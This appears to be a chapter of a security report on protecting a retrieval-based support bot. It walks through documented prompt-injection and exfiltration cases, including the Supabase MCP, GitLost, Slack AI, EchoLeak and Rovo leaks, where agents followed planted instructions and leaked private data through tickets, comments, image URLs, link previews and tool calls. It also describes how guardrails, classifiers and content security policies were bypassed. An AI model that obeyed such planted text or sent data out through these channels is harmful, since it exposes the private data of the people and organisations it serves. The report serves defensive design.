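| Missing, document excluded | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

Excluding unlabelled documents stopped the leak and lowered the scores by only about 0.02, so it is the better default. This does not prevent leaks from documents wrongly marked as public, because the bot treats those like any other public document. The company can find some of these errors by asking the bot questions from a test account with a contractor's rights and checking which passages it returns.

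Labels also go out of date. When the contractor's job ends, the wiki withdraws access at once, but the bot may still have last night's copy of the ACL. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updates to two parts of a split system, far shorter than the delay of up to a day with a nightly permissions copy. For sensitive documents, the program can check the asker's current rights in the wiki with each question, though this slows the reply.

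Withdrawing someone's access to a document doesn't remove copies of its text. If the bot saves answers for reuse, it may show a former contractor a reply it wrote from that document last month. Replies already posted in threads stay there until someone deletes them. Some vector indexes only mark a deleted passage as removed and keep its vector until the next rebuild. Liu and colleagues describe research by Chakraborttii and others in which an attacker partly reconstructed the text of deleted passages from such vectors. The attacker needs access to the stored index, so a customer in a chat thread couldn't do this, but someone with a stolen backup might.

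Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a company's own documents, copies content from those documents into the model, where search filters can't block it. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product is based on this idea. If the printer company fine-tuned a model on its wiki, the rule would bar that model from answering customers.

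### Why correct permissions aren't enough

Even with accurate labels, an attacker can exploit the asker's own access rights. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an email assistant. An outsider sends an employee a message with a hidden instruction, and the employee asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches the employee's mailbox, finds a confidential figure and includes it in the draft in a disguised form, so the employee sends it without noticing. The permission check does not prevent this leak, because the employee is entitled to see the figure.

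Bhatt and colleagues argue that detectors and output filters can only make the attack less likely, since the assistant can't distinguish the outsider's request from a legitimate one for the same figure. They say the attack also gets past CaMeL, a design that fixes the program's steps in advance so that retrieved text can't change them. Checking the recipient's access rights as well as the employee's stops the attack, because the figure never enters the assistant's context.

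That protection covers only the readers the program knows about. If a reply makes a browser contact an outside website, the site's owner becomes a reader whose access nobody checked. People allowed to read a document can also pass it on, and the bot may make it quick to extract a whole collection one question at a time.

### A support assistant that revealed its internal documents

A case from November 2026 shows what can happen when the system prompt is the main thing keeping internal text from the user. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), from the French security company Quarkslab, describes a test of a customer's support assistant before its launch. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, and all failed. The testers then specified the format of the answer instead of asking for information about the assistant. The first attempt of this kind failed, but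 the next, attempt 131, got something back.

The assistant never revealed its system prompt in more than 200 attempts, but it did disclose its tool calls, its safety classifier's output, retrieved documents and internal procedures written for support staff. Quarkslab published the details using a simplified replica, a fictional health insurer's assistant. The replica shows how the attack works, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

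El Yadini explains that a rule in the system prompt guards against certain questions but doesn't check the answer. The replica's server passed the model's output to the user unchanged. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. This is convincing for tool calls and classifier results, because the system produces them while answering and no document's ACL covers them. A program can send the user only the answer text and block anything that looks like internal data.

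An output filter protects documents less well than a permission check does. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected source. It eliminated long verbatim copying. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, compared with 60.0% without the filter. After a single question the figure was only 3.3%, so a one-question test would have made the filter look much better than it was.

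If the assistant had searched with a customer's access rights, staff-only procedures would never have reached the model. But a support bot may need those procedures to tell a customer how to make a claim or get a refund, in which case the company should write a version that customers may read and index that instead.

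## How private data leaves through a reply

Quarkslab's testers talked to the support assistant themselves, so whatever it disclosed appeared on their screens. An attacker who plants text in a forum or a mailbox isn't part of the conversation and needs another way to collect the data. If the bot posts its reply where the attacker can see it, as in the printer company's customer threads, the attacker can read the data there. If only the asker sees the reply, the attacker can try to make the bot write a web address on the attacker's server that contains the data.

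Most public accounts of these leaks come from companies that sell security products, such as Noma Security, PromptArmor, Cato Networks and Varonis. These companies have an incentive to make a flaw look severe, and the affected product's vendor has an incentive to make it look minor, so patches, bounties and official vulnerability records deserve more weight than how either side describes the flaw. The main cases are all demonstrations by researchers, and neither the researchers nor the vendors reported that anyone had used the flaws to steal real data.

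### Secrets written into a support ticket

Supabase provides databases for app developers. Its connector for AI agents uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. Once a developer installs the connector, a model can call it to look up and change database records.

In July 2025, a company called General Analysis showed how a customer could use the Supabase MCP connector to read a business's private data. Willison describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The business keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database, and the customer can only file a ticket and read the replies to it. The customer files a ticket containing instructions for an AI agent. Later, one of the business's developers asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the ticket, follows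 the instructions, looks up a private table of access tokens and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message, which the customer can read by opening the ticket.

The agent could read the tokens because it used Supabase's service role, an account exempt from row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, but confirms that the connector ran with higher privileges in this case. The database rules could stop the customer from reading the token table directly, but they no longer protected the tokens once the agent had copied them into a ticket the customer was allowed to read.

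Nobody had to click a link. The developer might have had to approve each of the agent's database queries, since Supabase notes that most MCP clients, including Cursor, require this. Supabase also warns that people tire of approving requests and may approve one while part of it is off screen.

Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. To prevent one, the company had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the results. It had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and has since planned other safeguards, including narrower access tokens.

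Supabase's documentation also recommended a read-only mode. As Willison points out, an agent in this mode can't write to the ticket, so the attacker has no way to receive the tokens through the database. This mode is enough for a developer who only wants a list of tickets. But a bot that answers tickets needs to write to them, and the attacker will read its replies.

Researchers had demonstrated similar leaks in the two preceding months. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrated one in June with a malicious ticket filed through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. When a support engineer used a model to process the ticket, the model used the engineer's permissions to collect internal data and wrote it into the ticket. The attacker never had access to the MCP server. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same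 title, was unsure whether Atlassian had fixed anything and recommended that a person confirm any reply an attacker might be able to see.

The demonstration from May involved GitHub, a site where developers keep code in public or private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison credits it to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. They put instructions in an issue, which is a bug report or request that outsiders can usually file on a public repository. According to BeyondMachines, the attack took effect when the repository's owner asked an agent to review the open issues. The agent then read private repositories and published their data on a public repository in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.

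### A private file in a public comment

In each of those cases, an employee or owner started the agent. With GitHub's Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, a team describes a routine task in plain text, and an agent based on Claude or GitHub's Copilot can carry it out whenever a chosen event occurs, without anyone asking. This makes it more like the help bot, which also posts without anyone approving its answer.

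In July 2026, Noma Security reported a leak from such a workflow under the name GitLost. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when an issue was assigned to someone, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

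The researchers opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting but included instructions to the agent among its requests. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub's automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README, a file that introduces a project, from one public and one private repository, then posted both in a public comment. The researchers had also targeted a third repository, but it had no README.

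Copilot's guardrails blocked the same instruction when the researchers gave it alone. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), adding one word made the model treat the instruction as a continuation of its existing task and follow it.

A README is usually less sensitive than the code beside it, but the workflow had read access to the repositories, so an attacker could probably have asked for other files. The attack also depended on someone or something assigning the issue. On a team that assigns issues by hand, a person would at least have seen this one first, although the researchers had written it to look routine.

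Noma tested on its own repositories, so the leak exposed nobody else's data. SiliconANGLE calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured and blames its broad permissions and a guardrail that the researchers could bypass through wording. Expert Insights' description fits the evidence better. GitHub's guidance already told teams to grant as few permissions as possible, and the product passes agents' posts through separate output jobs, which didn't stop the leak.

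Still, GitHub's product allowed the configuration, and GitHub hasn't fixed the flaw in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had suggested adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added it when the article appeared, and it didn't respond to a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site. Each organisation therefore has to find and restrict its own workflows.

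Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, argues that marking a repository private worked as a barrier only while every reader of the code was a human employee. An agent reads on the organisation's behalf but takes instructions from text written by outsiders, just as Hardy's compiler took file names from its users.

GitHub agents that review code contributions can be in the same position. The study *GitInject* (2026) examines agents that start when an outsider submits a contribution, before any maintainer has approved it. These agents read strangers' descriptions and comments while holding a token with access to the repository. They can also post comments that all contributors see and run commands on the machine that handles the review.

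### How a web address carries data

An attacker who can't see the reply can still get private data from it if the bot puts the data in a web address. An address can contain almost any text after the name of the site. If the help bot writes a link to an attacker's site with the hospital's name at the end, any program that opens the link sends the name to the attacker's server. The attacker doesn't need a real page at that address, because web servers normally log the addresses that visitors request.

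Microsoft (2025) lists links, images and tool calls among the ways researchers have taken data out of systems based on language models. Data leaves through a link when the reader clicks it, but a chat platform may also open the link to prepare a preview, and an agent with a browsing tool can open it itself. An image needs no click, because the reader's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the reply.

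| What opens the address | Who sends the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's click | The reader's browser | Slack AI, 2024 |
| The display of an image | The reader's browser | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 |
| A link preview | The chat platform's server | Anthropic's Slack connector, 2025 |
| A tool call by the agent | The service that runs the agent | Atlassian Rovo, 2026 |

An operator who checks only the text of replies can catch the first three kinds of address but not the fourth, which may never appear in a reply. Microsoft also describes covert channels. For example, if an attacker can observe whether the agent has called a certain tool, each call or absence of a call can reveal one bit of information. A web address can hold far more, such as a whole password or a paragraph of text.

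### Slack AI and the link that needed a click

Slack AI uses the messages in a company's Slack workspace to answer questions. In August 2024, it searched the asker's private channels and all public channels, even those the asker had never joined. PromptArmor found that someone with an account in the workspace could use this to get messages from private channels they couldn't access.

In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the victim has stored an API key, a password for programs, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When the victim asks Slack AI for the key, the search retrieves both messages. The model follows the instruction and writes an error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the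 key to the attacker.

The victim would have had trouble finding the cause, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, PromptArmor made Slack AI show a phishing link to someone who had asked for a summary of a manager's messages. This time the citation did lead to the attacker's channel, but the first demonstration showed that citations were not a reliable warning.

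PromptArmor reported the flaw on August 14. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient because any member is meant to be able to search messages in the workspace's public channels. Slack was right about the permissions, since the victim was entitled to read both messages. But Slack didn't address what the model did once it had both, or the outside website that received the result.

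PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that a malicious user with an account in the same workspace could phish for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* notes that Slack didn't name PromptArmor in the statement or directly confirm that it was about the same flaw, although the dates match.

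This attack required an account, so only insiders, guests and people with stolen logins could carry it out. That may have begun to change on August 14, when Slack AI also started drawing on uploaded files. PromptArmor considered it highly likely that a doctored PDF could have the same effect if an employee downloaded it and shared it in Slack, but it didn't test this because its tests had ended before the change.

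### EchoLeak and the image that needed none

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email an employee, and that email becomes part of what Copilot searches. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an attacker could steal data this way with a single email, a flaw they called EchoLeak.

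*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes what happened after the email arrived. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and the search returned part of the email along with internal documents. The email was long and covered many workplace subjects so that parts of it would match a wide range of questions. Its instructions made the model pick out sensitive information from the context and put it into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information out. Reddy and Gujral (2025) observe in *EchoLeak* that this would have looked like a broken image to the employee.

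Copilot had four protections that might have prevented or at least exposed this. One filtered Markdown, a notation that models use to format text and insert links and images. Another was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load a page's content.

| Protection | Intended effect | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block the email before the model reads it | The instructions seemed meant for the human recipient |
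| Removal of outside links and images | Delete Markdown addresses that lead outside the company | The filter missed another form of the notation |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser loading images from unlisted sites | A listed Microsoft Teams address would fetch outside pages on request |
| Source references | Show which documents the answer used | The injected text made the model leave the email out |

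Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier is probabilistic, so its failure is unsurprising. The link filter and the content security policy apply fixed rules, but they also failed, because a fixed rule gives a guarantee only for the cases it covers. The filter removed only the kinds of link it recognised, and the policy allowed a site without accounting for everything that site could do.

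Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. It published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on June 11. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence of attacks outside the research.

"Zero-click" in Ravia's title is accurate for the theft itself, since the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email. Ravia also uses the case to promote Aim's own guardrails as protection for any RAG application, but gives no test results.

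Microsoft says it blocked leaks through Markdown images after a report by the researcher Johann Rehberger, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. But the security company Checkmarx later demonstrated a leak through an image in Copilot Chat, and writes that Microsoft didn't commit to a fix because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. An operator who builds on a vendor's assistant therefore can't assume that a block in one product also exists in another.

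### Atlassian Rovo and the agent that opened the address itself

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira (work tracking), Confluence (a wiki), and other services that a company connects to them. In 2026, two security companies independently found ways to make Rovo send out data. The two methods differed in how the attacker's text reached Rovo.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that starts when a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo search Jira and Confluence, add what it finds to a URL on the attacker's site, and open that URL with its tool for reading web pages. Rovo doesn't ask the user to approve the request. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the leak.

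PromptArmor lists support tickets, connected services and web pages as other possible sources of the instructions, so the victim would not need to find and upload a doctored file. The victim still has to make a request that brings the text into Rovo's context. PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click" because Rovo sends the data without further approval, but The Hacker News (2026) questions that label because the attack depends on the victim's request.

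Administrators can turn off web search in Rovo, but the leak still worked in PromptArmor's test with this setting off. Turning it off stopped Rovo from searching the web but didn't remove the tool that opens web pages. PromptArmor says Rovo also displays Markdown images in its answers, which could be another way for data to leak, but PromptArmor doesn't demonstrate a full attack of that kind on Rovo.

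PromptArmor reported the problem on May 23, 2026, and received a case number two days later. It followed up in June and July but heard nothing more. When it published its findings on August 5, it said Rovo was still vulnerable. As of August 8, The Hacker News could not confirm any later fix.

The other finding, RovoBlast, is better supported. Varonis found that a link to Rovo could contain a complete prompt. If a signed-in user clicked the link, Rovo ran the prompt with that user's access rights and sent the results to an outside server in an image address. The proof of concept extracted a private API key from Confluence. The reporter also tested the method on Jira and on data from connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on July 8 and paid a $6,000 bounty, and the reporter confirmed the fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover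 RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Varonis published its analysis on August 7.

Training a model to distrust retrieved documents probably wouldn't have stopped RovoBlast, because the attacker's text arrived where the user's prompt normally goes, with nothing to show that it came from someone else. The PromptArmor case is the more typical indirect injection and, unlike RovoBlast, has no confirmed fix.

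In both cases, Rovo could send out only what the signed-in user was allowed to read, but that is still a lot when a company has connected its tickets, wiki, mail and files to one assistant. Neither report found evidence of attacks on real organisations, but as The Hacker News points out, that doesn't rule them out.

### Link previews

When someone posts a link in Slack or Discord, the platform usually fetches the page to show its title and a picture below the message. Developers call this unfurling. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) explains why this is dangerous when a chatbot with access to private data posts the link. An injected instruction can make the bot include a link with private data in its address, and the platform opens the link before anyone clicks it.

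This makes a posting bot easier to exploit than Slack AI was in PromptArmor's test, where the victim had to click. It also bypasses defences in the reader's browser, such as a content security policy, which can stop the browser from loading an image but has no effect on requests from Slack's servers.

One of the example connectors that Anthropic published when it introduced MCP had this flaw. The connector let agents read and post Slack messages. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an agent using it could leak data through Slack's preview bots without anyone clicking a link. The entry rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Anthropic had already stopped maintaining the connector, so Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* advises people who still use it to assess the threat and patch the code themselves.

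A program that posts to Slack can prevent this leak by setting two options, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false, which turns off previews for the links in that message. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* uses Slack apps to show how to prevent the leak. The operator should set both options in the code that posts the reply rather than let the model control them, because an injected instruction could cause the model to change them.

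The printer company loses little by turning off previews, since customers can still open a link to the manual. But they can also click on a malicious link, and if an employee copies one into a new message, Slack may generate a preview for that message. The company therefore also needs to check which links the bot may post.

### Checking images, links and secrets before posting

The simplest defense against image leaks is to block images from outside sites. Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that a filter in Gemini identifies outside image addresses and "will not render them". A help bot that answers in text rarely needs such images, and the company can host its own diagrams. If the bot posts in Slack or another company's product, the operator can't set that product's content security policy, so the program has to remove outside images before it posts.

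The operator can keep a list of permitted destinations and delete links to any other site. EchoLeak suggests two precautions. The program should interpret the reply the same way as the software that will display it, then check every address, including those in unusual notation. The list should exclude any service that redirects visitors or fetches other pages for them. Reddy and Gujral recommend following redirects to their final destination before allowing a link.

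The printer company could go further and stop the model from writing addresses at all. The model would name the passage it used, and the program would insert the address stored with that passage. Because the program stored the address before the customer asked, the address can't contain anything from the current context. A link to a forum post might still lead readers to bad advice, but it wouldn't carry the hospital's name to the post's author.

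OpenAI uses a related principle to keep agents that open web pages from quietly leaking a user's data through an address. The agent automatically opens only addresses that are already public, since an address made up during a conversation might contain private data. For other addresses, ChatGPT can warn that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, according to Gend's *AI agent link safety*. A check like this would have been relevant to Rovo, which had no protection against opening addresses it had put together itself. OpenAI doesn't present the check as protection against misleading content or harmful instructions on the pages the agent opens.

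Removing secrets from replies is the only one of these measures that also helps when the attacker can read the thread. A scanner can recognise many passwords and API keys by their form. Reddy and Gujral also suggest flagging long strings of random-looking characters, which may be encoded data. But a scanner may miss a hospital's name or text from a private README because it looks like ordinary writing. It is better to keep such documents out of the context.

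Reddy and Gujral include a table showing which defences would stop each step of EchoLeak. They expect link lists, strict content security policies and human review to stop the leak itself, and expect marking outside text and scanning for personal data to fail when used alone. They refer to results "in our tests" but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table contains their reasoned predictions.

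The last three columns below are also estimates. They show what each measure would probably have done in the cases described here, based on how the data left.

| Case | Way out | Click on a link | Status | Block outside images | Allow only listed links | Remove secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase, 2025 | Message in the ticket | No | Added safeguards, no complete fix | No effect | No effect | Would catch recognisable tokens |
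| GitLost, 2026 | Public comment | No | No fix in code as of July 2026 | No effect | No effect | Unlikely to catch a README |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Link in a private answer | Yes | Patched August 2024 | No effect | Would stop it | Would catch a recognisable key |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Image in a private answer | No | Fixed May 2025 | Would stop it | Would stop it if the list left out the Teams address | Depends on the data |
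| Rovo, uploaded file, 2026 | Page opened by the agent | No | Fix unconfirmed as of August 2026 | No effect | Only if the list covers tool requests | Only if the scan covers tool requests |
| RovoBlast, 2026 | Image address requested by the agent | Yes, to start the attack | Fixed July 2026 | Only if the block covers tool requests | Only if the list covers tool requests | Only if the scan covers tool requests |
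| Anthropic's Slack connector, 2025 | Link preview | No | No longer maintained | No effect | Would stop it | Depends on the data |

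## Limiting the bot's credentials and posting rights

The printer company should also limit what the bot's accounts can do, because checks on replies miss some private text and these limits help even when nobody notices an attack. The designers can choose the limits by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes and asking what the attacker could then do.

### Least privilege for the help bot

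Giving the help bot an employee's account is the quickest way to build it, but the bot could then read and edit the whole wiki, post in any thread and order spare parts. Anyone who manipulated the model could do the same through the bot. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the rights its task needs. The help bot needs few rights because it only has to answer questions in the threads where people ask them.

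| Right | With an employee's account | With least privilege | Attack this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The whole wiki and all tickets | Manuals, approved forum threads and a few named wiki pages | Fetching the note about the hospital |
| Editing | Any wiki page | Nothing | Planting more instructions in the wiki |
| Acting | Posting, deleting, ordering parts | Posting one reply | Ordering a pallet of parts |
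| Destination | Any thread | The thread with the question | Posting in every customer's thread |

An easy mistake is to have the model write the number of the thread to reply in as part of its output, where an injected instruction can change it. If the posting program instead copies the number from the message the bot is answering, nothing the model writes can send the reply elsewhere.

The company should also split the credentials between two programs, giving a read-only key to the one that runs the model and a write key to the one that posts replies. The model can't reveal or misuse the write key because it never has access to it.

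An attacker who controls the model can still decide what the reply says. A planted forum post could make the bot recommend a harmful driver in every thread where the search returns that post. The restrictions also create work for employees, who now have to order any part a customer's printer needs.

### How GitHub separates proposing from posting

GitHub built a similar separation into Agentic Workflows. In *Under the hood*, GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it is supposed to use. The workflows run on GitHub Actions, an automation system in which all parts of a task normally share the same access. Without the separation, a fooled agent could find keys in configuration files and publish them in a comment.

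To prevent this, GitHub runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. Other containers hold the keys for the language model and for outside tools, and the agent sends its requests through those containers. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach.

In a sample workflow from GitHub, four jobs share the work:

| Job | Task | Permission |
|---|---|---|
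| Activation | Check authorisation and clean the input | Not listed |
| Agent | Analyse a file | Read the repository's contents |
| Detection | Look for malicious output | None |
| Comment | Post a comment | Write to issues |

The agent proposes each change as a structured request with named fields, such as a title and a body for a new issue. GitHub holds these requests until the agent has finished. Other programs then discard requests of any type the team hasn't allowed, limit the number of requests, moderate the content and remove secrets. They can also strip out web addresses. A job with write permission carries out the remaining requests only after these steps.

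GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository, but it can still do so indirectly through the jobs that run after it. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, those jobs may publish content or even merge code without human review, depending on how the team has configured them.

| Layer | What a fooled agent can't do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent job | Edit code itself | Read everything its access covers |
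| Keys in other containers | Publish those keys | Publish private documents |
| Firewall | Send data to an unlisted site | Put data in a comment |
| List of allowed outputs | Merge code if the team allows only comments | Propose a harmful comment |
| Cap on outputs | Flood a project with comments | Post one harmful comment |
| Removal of secrets and links | Publish a recognisable password | Publish private text that looks ordinary |
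| Detection job | Publish output that the detector blocks | Publish output that the detector misses |

The default caps are one comment and one new issue per run, but these do little to limit how much each post discloses. The body of an issue can be up to 65,000 characters long, enough for most internal documents.

The protection also varies by type of output. The team sets the destination in advance for comments in Linear, a service for tracking work. In Jira, however, the agent supplies the issue key, so an injected instruction could make it comment on any issue that the posting job's credential can reach. A company copying this design for a help bot should set the destination in advance, as in the Linear version.

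Teams can also bypass the staged process. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A developer who gives the agent write access to save time removes the separation for that workflow.

The bot also needs a safe default for when a check fails. One automated comment on GitHub's *feat* (2026), a July code change, came from a workflow whose threat detector had produced no result. The detector was set only to warn, so the workflow opened a new pull request anyway and asked for manual review. That may be acceptable for proposed code, which someone still has to merge. But customers would read a help bot's reply before anyone reviewed it, so the bot should hold the reply when the detector fails.

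GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes a staged mode that simulates a workflow's changes without making them, so a team can test the workflow before launch. The printer company could do the same with planted test passages to see which replies its posting program would let through.

### Why staged outputs didn't stop GitLost

In the GitLost attack, a public issue made an agent publish a private README. The attack required neither write access nor a stolen key. The settings that Noma Security lists let the agent read private repositories and post comments, so the agent was allowed both to read the README and to propose a comment containing its text.

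Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability and says its root cause is the failure to separate the operator's instructions from untrusted text. It also reports that the attack worked when something other than an assignment started the workflow, so requiring an employee to assign each issue would not have protected those workflows.

Others, including Expert Insights, blame the configuration. Wing Security's *GitLost isn’t a bug but it is your problem* argues that the attacker exploited permissions the agent already had, not a software flaw.

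GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that agents can't read other repositories by default, and that a team that wants them to must supply a personal access token, a key whose owner chooses its rights. GitHub's February 2026 description of its built-in token confirms that this token can't open other repositories. Someone therefore had to widen the agent's access before the attack could work.

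But the product made it easy to give the agent too much access. Once a team had supplied a token, the agent could by default read every repository the token covered, according to GitHub's documentation from May. The team could restrict this with the `allowed-repos` setting, but had to know to do so. A token added to let an agent read one private project might also let it read dozens of others.

For a team running such a workflow, the configuration is the more useful explanation because the team can replace a broad token today but can't make the model immune to injection. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends GitHub Apps over personal tokens for access across repositories. In June, GitHub had also removed one reason for keeping personal tokens by letting workflows run on the built-in token (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). Reading another private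 repository still required separate authentication.

### What GitHub changed afterwards

*GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a newsletter from the security vendor Kiteworks, reports that GitHub updated its documentation after Noma's disclosure and that Noma considers the underlying design flaw unresolved.

On July 12, six days after Noma's disclosure, GitHub merged a setting that lets a team opt out of protections against data flowing from private to public repositories. The gateway that connects the agent to its tools has two such protections. One appears to restrict the agent to public repositories, and the other considers whether the destination is public. A team can exempt particular tools from the destination check, but strict mode, which is on by default, prevents the team from turning off both protections entirely.

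These protections address the combination that made GitLost possible. It isn't clear that GitLost prompted them, since the code change doesn't mention it and the gateway's specification already defined the underlying settings. *Under the hood* had also described forthcoming rules based on whether a repository is public or private. By April, the gateway's documentation, GitHub's *gh aw mcpg*, described policies on what an agent may read and where it may write.

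GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on October 28. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the release added enclaves, isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Teams can also require a reviewer before any write job runs.

GitHub's other approach is to limit whose text the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that can hide content written by people the project hasn't approved. GitHub sets the threshold to "approved" by default for public repositories and applies none for private ones. This suits an agent that sorts issues from trusted contributors. The help bot has to answer strangers, so it can't use such a filter on their questions, but the company could use one on the forum posts the bot retrieves.

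### Supabase's advice to stay away from live data

Supabase also began restricting access after its warnings and classifiers did not eliminate the risk of leaks through its MCP connector. By September 2025, developers could confine the agent to one project and switch off groups of tools, in addition to using the read-only mode. Supabase still considered prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode, because an agent that can't change data can still disclose it.

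Supabase's strongest recommendation was never to connect an agent to a live database. It advised developers to use a test database or a copy with the personal details removed. Supabase admitted that many people building apps with AI work directly on their live database and have no test copy, so those most at risk may find this advice the hardest to follow.

The printer company could give the bot an anonymised copy of old support tickets, which would keep the fixes but leave out customers' details. However, the bot then couldn't tell customers when their repairs will be finished, and a program that removes names may miss one in the middle of a sentence.

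Supabase was also planning a connector that would use a database's existing permissions and row-level security policies. That would address the weakness in the support-ticket demonstration, where the agent's account was exempt from those policies.

### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three risky properties in a session, so the printer company has three ways to restrict the bot.

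| Property the company removes | Resulting bot | What it loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Answers employees from manuals and staff notes | Customers' questions and forum fixes | A staff note may contain a customer's pasted text |
| Private data | Answers customers from manuals and forum posts | The wiki and tickets | A forum post can cause a false answer |
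| Posting and outside communication | Drafts answers for an employee to read | Immediate replies | The employee may pass on a bad draft |

The last version has to display its drafts without loading outside images or opening links, or it can still send data out.

Willison objected to Meta's original diagram of the rule, which marked every pair of properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta then relabelled the pairs as "lower risk".

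An agent that needs all three properties can sometimes split its work between sessions, so that text from one never enters the context of the next. If it can't, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves the agent's actions or by another reliable check. A bot that answers customers from both the wiki and the forum needs this supervision.

### Design patterns that limit what retrieved text can do

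Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower tasks. Here is how each might work in the help bot:

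| Pattern | In the help bot | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a prewritten answer and never reads retrieved text | No answers to new problems |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all the steps before the search runs | No second search based on what the first one found |
| Map-reduce | Separate model calls read one passage each and return a fixed type of result, such as yes or no | Little detail survives from each passage |
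| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the passages, and another reads them but can't use tools | The planning model can't adapt to what the passages say |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a separate model | Harder to build, and unexpected documents can break the program |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | The answer may miss details of the question |

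The patterns don't all address the same attacker. Removing the customer's message from the context protects against a customer manipulating the answer, but not against a planted forum post, which stays in the context. Map-reduce handles the forum post better. If each post gets its own model call, which decides only whether that post reports the same fault, a malicious post can spoil its own result but can't change how the model reads the others.

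Planning in advance protects the choice of actions more than their content. Suppose a bot plans to search the manuals and forum, write an answer and post it in the current thread. An injected instruction can't add an order for spare parts to that plan, but it can still change the answer, and posting the answer is often the most consequential thing a retrieval bot does.

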